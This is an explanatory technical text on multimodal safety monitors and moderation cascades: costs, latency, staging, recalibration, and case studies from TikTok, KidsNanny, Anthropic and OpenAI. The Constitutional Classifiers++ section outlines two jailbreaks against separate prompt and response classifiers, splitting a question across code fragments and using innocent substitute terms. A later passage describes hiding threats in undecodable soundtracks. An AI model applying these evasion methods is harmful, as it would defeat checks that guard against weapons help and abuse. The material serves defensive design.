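Cloudflare publishes prices and response times for its monitors. Clef-omni, which processes text, images, audio and video, costs $0.15 per million input tokens, and Clef-flash, which processes only text and images, costs $0.038. If posts average 2,000 tokens, checking a million costs $300 with Clef-omni and $76 with Clef-flash. Clef-omni takes about 20 milliseconds for text, under 100 for an image or a recording, and about 300 for a 21-second video with sound. Response times increase with input length. The median for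 Clef, a larger text-and-image model, rises from 152 milliseconds at about 800 tokens to 1,635 at about 16,000.

The model processes 21 seconds of video in 300 milliseconds, which is 70 times faster than the video plays. In a live stream, most of the delay therefore comes from waiting for the evidence. If the monitor receives speech in ten-second chunks, no model can process a threat made at the start of a chunk until ten seconds later. Shorter chunks reduce the wait but split more sentences.

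### Retraining, recalibration and explanations

With separate detectors, a team can retrain one without changing the others, but the rule that combines their scores depends on each detector's error rates. In the earlier worked example, an alarm from the text detector added ln(0.9/0.05), or 2.9, to the log-odds of harm. If retraining for a broader policy doubles its false-alarm rate to 10%, an alarm should add only 2.2. An operator who keeps the old figure will give the text too much weight, so each retrained detector needs to be recalibrated on labelled posts.

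Retraining a large model can take less than a day. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a video monitor that TikTok built on a language model that takes in images. Training it on general and moderation data together took about 20 hours on eight A100 processors. Training on general data first and then on moderation data took about as long in total and gave an F1 of 61.0%, compared with 61.3% for training on both together. After a policy change, the team would only need to repeat the moderation stage, which took 10.5 hours. Collecting new labels and retesting every channel usually takes longer than retraining.

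Some monitors take the policy as input with each item, so they don't need retraining when the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, applies a policy that the operator writes to text. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, this lets teams update their rules quickly, and they can also read the model's reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the model can need a lot of time and computing, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate. An operator could use such a model in the first weeks of a new rule, while people label enough posts to train a cheaper classifier.

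Written explanations also take time because a language model produces them one token at a time. GuardReasoner-Omni's explanations average 177 tokens, which would take 1.8 seconds at 100 tokens per second. Clef-omni avoids this delay by returning only probabilities. An operator can compromise by generating explanations only for items that go to a human reviewer.

A simpler aid is to tell the reviewer which channel caused the flag. OpenAI's moderation model from September 2024 reads text and images and lists which types of input triggered each policy category. This helps when the harm is in one channel, but for the mushroom pairs, the reviewer would need to know which words go with which part of the picture.

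### How a staged monitor saves computing

A staged monitor works in four steps:

1. The first stage gives every item a suspicion score.
2. Items below a threshold pass without further checks.
3. The judge examines the rest, ideally with all the original channels.
4. The judge's verdict, or a combination of both scores, decides whether to pass the item, block it or send it to a person.

Let c₁ be the cost of the first stage, c₂ the cost of the judge, and e the share of items that go to the judge. The average cost per item is

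c₁ + e × c₂

If the first stage costs 1 unit per item, the judge costs 40 units per item, and 5% of items go to the judge, the average cost is 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 3 units per item, compared with 40 if the judge alone checked every item.

The share of harmful items that the whole monitor catches is

d₁ × d₂

where d₁ is the share of harmful items that the first stage sends on and d₂ is the share of those that the judge catches. If the first stage misses 10% of harmful items, the whole monitor can't catch more than 90%, even with a perfect judge.

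Suppose the monitor handles a million posts, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first stage sends the judge 50,000 posts, including 900 harmful ones. The judge misses 5% of the harmful posts it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Judge on every post | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 40 million units | 3 million units |
| Harmful posts caught | 950 | 855 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 9,990 | 491 |

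The actual drop in false alarms is probably smaller. One classifier has already scored the harmless posts that reach the judge as suspicious, so the judge is likely to flag more than 1% of them. If it flagged 10%, there would be 4,910 false alarms.

Lowering the first stage's threshold raises both detection and cost. If the first stage now passes 15% of posts to the next stage and misses 3% of harmful ones, the average cost rises to 7 units and the monitor catches about 922 harmful posts. Catching the extra 67 or so posts costs another 4 million units, or about 60,000 per post. An operator can compare that figure with the cost of finding the same posts through user reports or human review.

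Staging shortens the average wait but lengthens the longest one. If the first stage takes 20 milliseconds, the judge takes 300, and 5% of posts go to the judge, the average wait is 35 milliseconds, but those posts take 320.

### Harm that never reaches the judge

The arithmetic above treats all harmful posts alike. But some posts, such as the harmful mushroom pairs, are harmful only in combination, and there is no reason to expect a first stage made of separate detectors to send these to the next stage more often than harmless ones.

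The overall miss rate can hide this failure. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 harmful posts are of this kind, and the first stage sends on 5% of them, the same share as for all posts, so it misses about 47. If it also misses 53 of the other 950, its overall miss rate is still 10%, even though it misses about 95% of the posts where the operator most needs a joint judge.

TikTok's system shows how hard such misses are to notice. Its first stage compares each new video with a collection of known risky videos and sends only similar ones to the language model. Moderators can cover a new kind of violation by adding examples to the collection, without retraining. But a video whose parts all look ordinary may resemble nothing in the collection. The bus-stop clip would probably look like any other street scene if the comparison relied mainly on the pictures.

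The first stage removes 97.5% of videos, and Wang and colleagues report that the system costs 1.5% as much as running the language model on everything. A judge that examines 2.5% of videos should cost at least 2.5% as much, so the reported figure makes sense only if those videos are cheaper than average to process. In live trials on 12 kinds of violation, the system took action on 41% more videos and its precision rose by 19%. However, the 50,000 videos in the offline test all came from those the first stage had sent on, so the test measured the judge and couldn't show what the first stage had missed, a risk the TikTok team acknowledges.

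Operators have several ways to reduce these losses:

- **Lower thresholds** work when each part looks slightly suspicious. In the rooftop example, the text and the photo each scored 0.4, so a first stage that sends on anything above 0.3 would catch the pair. For the mushroom pairs, the threshold would have to be so low that everything went to the judge.
- **Random samples** of the remaining posts mainly measure the losses, and slowly. In the worked example, the first stage clears 950,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful. Sending 1% of them to the judge adds 0.38 units to the average cost and includes about one harmful post per million uploads. At a million uploads a day, the operator would need about a month to collect 30.
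- **A small joint model as the first stage** can relate the channels from the start. It might read the caption, a few small frames and a summary of the sound. Its training data must include combinations that are harmful only together, or it may learn to score each channel separately.

An operator can also send an item on because it has several informative channels, even if none raises an alarm. KidsNanny, a commercial monitor for images that children might encounter, uses a version of this rule.

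### KidsNanny's image check and text judge

*KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose first stage classifies the image and lists the objects in it. If the image looks unsafe or ambiguous, or if the program detects text in it, a 7-billion-parameter language model makes the final decision. That model receives the extracted text and the object labels but not the image, so it could connect the words "I want to fly" with a rooftop only if the object detector had a label for rooftops.

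KidsNanny's image check takes 11.7 milliseconds, and its full process takes 120. On the same graphics card, ShieldGemma-2, which processes the image directly, took 1,136 milliseconds, and LlavaGuard, which also writes an explanation, took 4,138. The 11.7-millisecond figure may understate KidsNanny's minimum delay, because the program has to look for text in every image before it can skip the language model.

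The language model added little on the main test, which had 1,054 images from a benchmark's sexual-content category. It caught two more of the 683 unsafe images and removed ten of the 133 false alarms, raising accuracy from 80.3% to 81.4%.

The text judge should matter most when the harm is in the writing, but only 44 test images were of this kind:

| Monitor | Caught, of 25 unsafe images | Wrongly flagged, of 19 safe images |
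|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny | 25 | 8 |
| ShieldGemma-2 | 21 | 14 |
| LlavaGuard | 14 | 7 |

The monitor caught all 25, but its true miss rate could still be about 11%, and it wrongly flagged nearly half of the safe images. Panchal and colleagues also built the product, chose the test images and ran the comparison. Their results support extracting text from images, but don't show that this design is generally more accurate than a model that processes the image directly.

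Sending every image that contains writing to the judge is affordable only if most images contain none. On a platform where nearly every post has a caption, this rule would send almost everything to the judge.

### Judging prompts and responses together in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's monitors for its Claude models handle only text, but their design involves a similar choice about where to combine evidence, because a monitor can judge the prompt and the response separately or together. Anthropic trains the monitors to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using synthetic examples based on a written set of rules called a constitution.

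The earlier design judged prompts with one classifier and responses with another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around it. In one, attackers scattered a dangerous question across harmless-looking pieces of computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. In the other, they told the model to use innocent substitutes, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the response looked harmless without the prompt. In both cases, some of the evidence is in how the prompt and response relate.

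The team therefore built a classifier that reads each response together with its prompt, then added stages to reduce the computation it needed. They paid people to search for high-risk attacks, defined as those that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
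| One classifier for both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small joint classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Joint judgement did better on these counts, but they are too small to rank the systems reliably. At the separate classifiers' rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk attacks instead of two. The joint classifier also read responses with a larger model than the earlier system did, so the improvement may not come entirely from reading the prompt and response together.

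In the third system, the first stage costs about a third as much as the judge and sends the judge about 10% of exchanges. If the judge costs 1 per exchange, the system averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Sending fewer exchanges to the judge would save little more, so the team had to find a cheaper first stage. The system cost 5.4 times less than the single joint classifier. A newer judge model and other technical improvements accounted for a factor of three, and staging for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

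The production version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. A probe calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model has already produced while writing its response:

z = W · ψ + b

Here ψ contains the model's internal values, and W and b are learned weights. For a 27-billion-parameter model, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the judge, and the monitor then combines their scores:

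final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × judge

Keeping the probe's score helps because the probe shares fewer errors with the judge than a second external classifier does. A platform that checks people's uploads has no protected model for a probe to read. If it already computes features of each upload for search or recommendations, a first stage that needs little compute could use those instead.

The first stage reads prompt and response together, so it doesn't have the blind spot of separate detectors. But expert attackers outside the paid programme still got the third system to answer all the dangerous questions.

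The classifiers in the original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper (2025) added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, measured on 5,000 conversations. If the 2026 baseline with separate classifiers added a similar percentage to the cost, the production version would add less than 1%.

### Verdicts before the end of a sentence

The same monitor has to judge a response while the model is still writing it, much as a speech monitor has to judge a sentence before it ends. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same words, ordinary training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening, even though it is harmless.

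Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position t in the text a weight based on the probe's own score there:

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / (sum of exp(z/τ) over all positions)

The setting τ controls how strongly training concentrates on high scores. With τ at 1, a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for low scores at the start of a harmful exchange, but heavily penalizes a single high score in a harmless one.

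Training also averages the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a block. A language model writes 16 tokens in a moment, but a person speaking at about three tokens a second takes around five seconds. A monitor for live speech would need to average over fewer tokens, which would probably cause more false alarms.

### OpenAI's checks around image generation

OpenAI uses several checks because a request can become harmful at different points. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the protection around an image generator released in September:

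1. A language model checks the request and can refuse it before generation starts.
2. A multimodal reasoning model checks the text and any uploaded images.
3. The system analyses uploaded images together with the prompt to detect malicious edits.
4. The reasoning model checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

OpenAI described the previous version's checks before generation as separate classifiers for text and uploaded images. The combined analysis fills an important gap, because a photo of a real person and a request to change the clothing can each be acceptable alone but harmful together. The final check can still catch harm that wasn't apparent from the request, but only after the system has spent the compute to generate the picture.

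OpenAI tested the system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the main model, 77.0% of prompts produced a safe picture, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe picture. The checks therefore stopped about 95% of the prompts that didn't produce a safe picture. That share was 99% for sexual content but only 78% for wrongdoing, such as help with crime. The previous version produced unsafe pictures for 1.64% of prompts overall, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The card doesn't report what share of harmless requests the checks refuse.

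Some checks run after the user has received an answer. For biological risks, OpenAI uses more capable reasoning models and human reviewers to look for patterns of misuse, and it can suspend accounts. These checks can't prevent the first harmful answer, but they can use evidence from many conversations.

A model that generates video with speech would also need checks on its frames and soundtrack. OpenAI (2025) stated in a policy document that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, but didn't explain how it combines their results.

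### A specialised detector for child abuse images

For some harms, a single-channel detector is the right choice. An image of child sexual abuse is illegal in most countries whatever its caption, so a monitor doesn't need the text to recognise it. Training data is also very restricted, and most developers of joint models can't add such images to theirs. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, gave OpenAI controlled access to material from past cases for an image classifier documented in a November model card (OpenAI, 2026).

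A program that needs little computing power first compares each upload with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, a method called hash matching. The classifier then looks for abuse images that nobody has identified before, and people review what it flags. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations can use the classifier for free, but must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

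Reducing false alarms is especially important here because reviewing the images can harm reviewers' mental health. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. If both tools find the same number, each flag from the new classifier is about 1.9 times (1/0.52) as likely to be correct. At one company that tested the classifier, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new abuse images.

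Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal reported in the model card caught only 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other groups. If an operator uses this classifier as a first stage at the same threshold, no later judge can catch more than 61.3% of the images tagged as showing Black children. A lower threshold would catch more but also send more images to reviewers. Other makers of such classifiers don't publish comparable figures, so operators can't tell whether a different product would do better.

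A specialised image detector also can't assess a post that pairs an ordinary photo of a child with a sexual caption, so the operator still needs a monitor that processes the image and text together.

### Missing channels

Monitors often receive incomplete uploads, for example because an image link is broken or a speech recogniser has crashed. If each channel has its own detector, the monitor can still use the remaining scores, but a single network trained on complete items may behave unpredictably. One solution is to train a separate model for each combination of channels, but four channels have 15 combinations, so this quickly becomes expensive to maintain.

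*UniSafe* (Antar, Ador and colleagues, 2026) describes a single classifier that accepts an image, a text or both. Fixed encoders turn each channel into a list of numbers, and small trained networks convert the lists into a shared format. The program averages the available lists and calculates a harm score from the average. Training hides each channel 30% of the time, a technique called modality dropout.

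The researchers tested it on 500 items from the Hateful Memes dataset. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful meme scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Available channels | UniSafe | Separate model for each case |
|---|---|---|
| Image and text | 0.6865 | 0.6853 |
| Image only | 0.6509 | 0.6518 |
| Text only | 0.6489 | 0.6455 |

UniSafe's advantage is that the operator maintains one model instead of three. Hiding channels during training raised its image-only score from 0.6424 to 0.6509 and lowered its score on complete memes from 0.6892 to 0.6865. With only 500 memes, these differences are too small to matter.

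The comparison model for complete memes, which Antar and colleagues call "late fusion", joins the two lists and passes them to a small network. By the sensor engineers' definitions, that is feature-level fusion. UniSafe itself is closer to adding separate scores. With both channels present, its score before conversion to a probability is

½ W · z_image + ½ W · z_text + b

where the two z terms are the converted lists, and W and b are learned weights. This is one number for the image plus one for the text, so UniSafe can't solve the mushroom case. The tie suggests that the joined-feature network gained little from its ability to relate the channels on these memes. Both models were also weak, with accuracy below 60% on complete memes.

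If the text is missing, the formula doubles the image's contribution from ½ W · z_image to W · z_image. This may be reasonable when a channel fails at random, but an uploader could exploit it by putting the threat in a soundtrack that the monitor's software can't open.

A monitor should therefore distinguish between a video with no soundtrack and one whose soundtrack it failed to decode. It can judge the silent video on its other channels. For the undecoded soundtrack, it should try another decoder. If that also fails and users could still hear the sound, it should hold the post or send it to a person.
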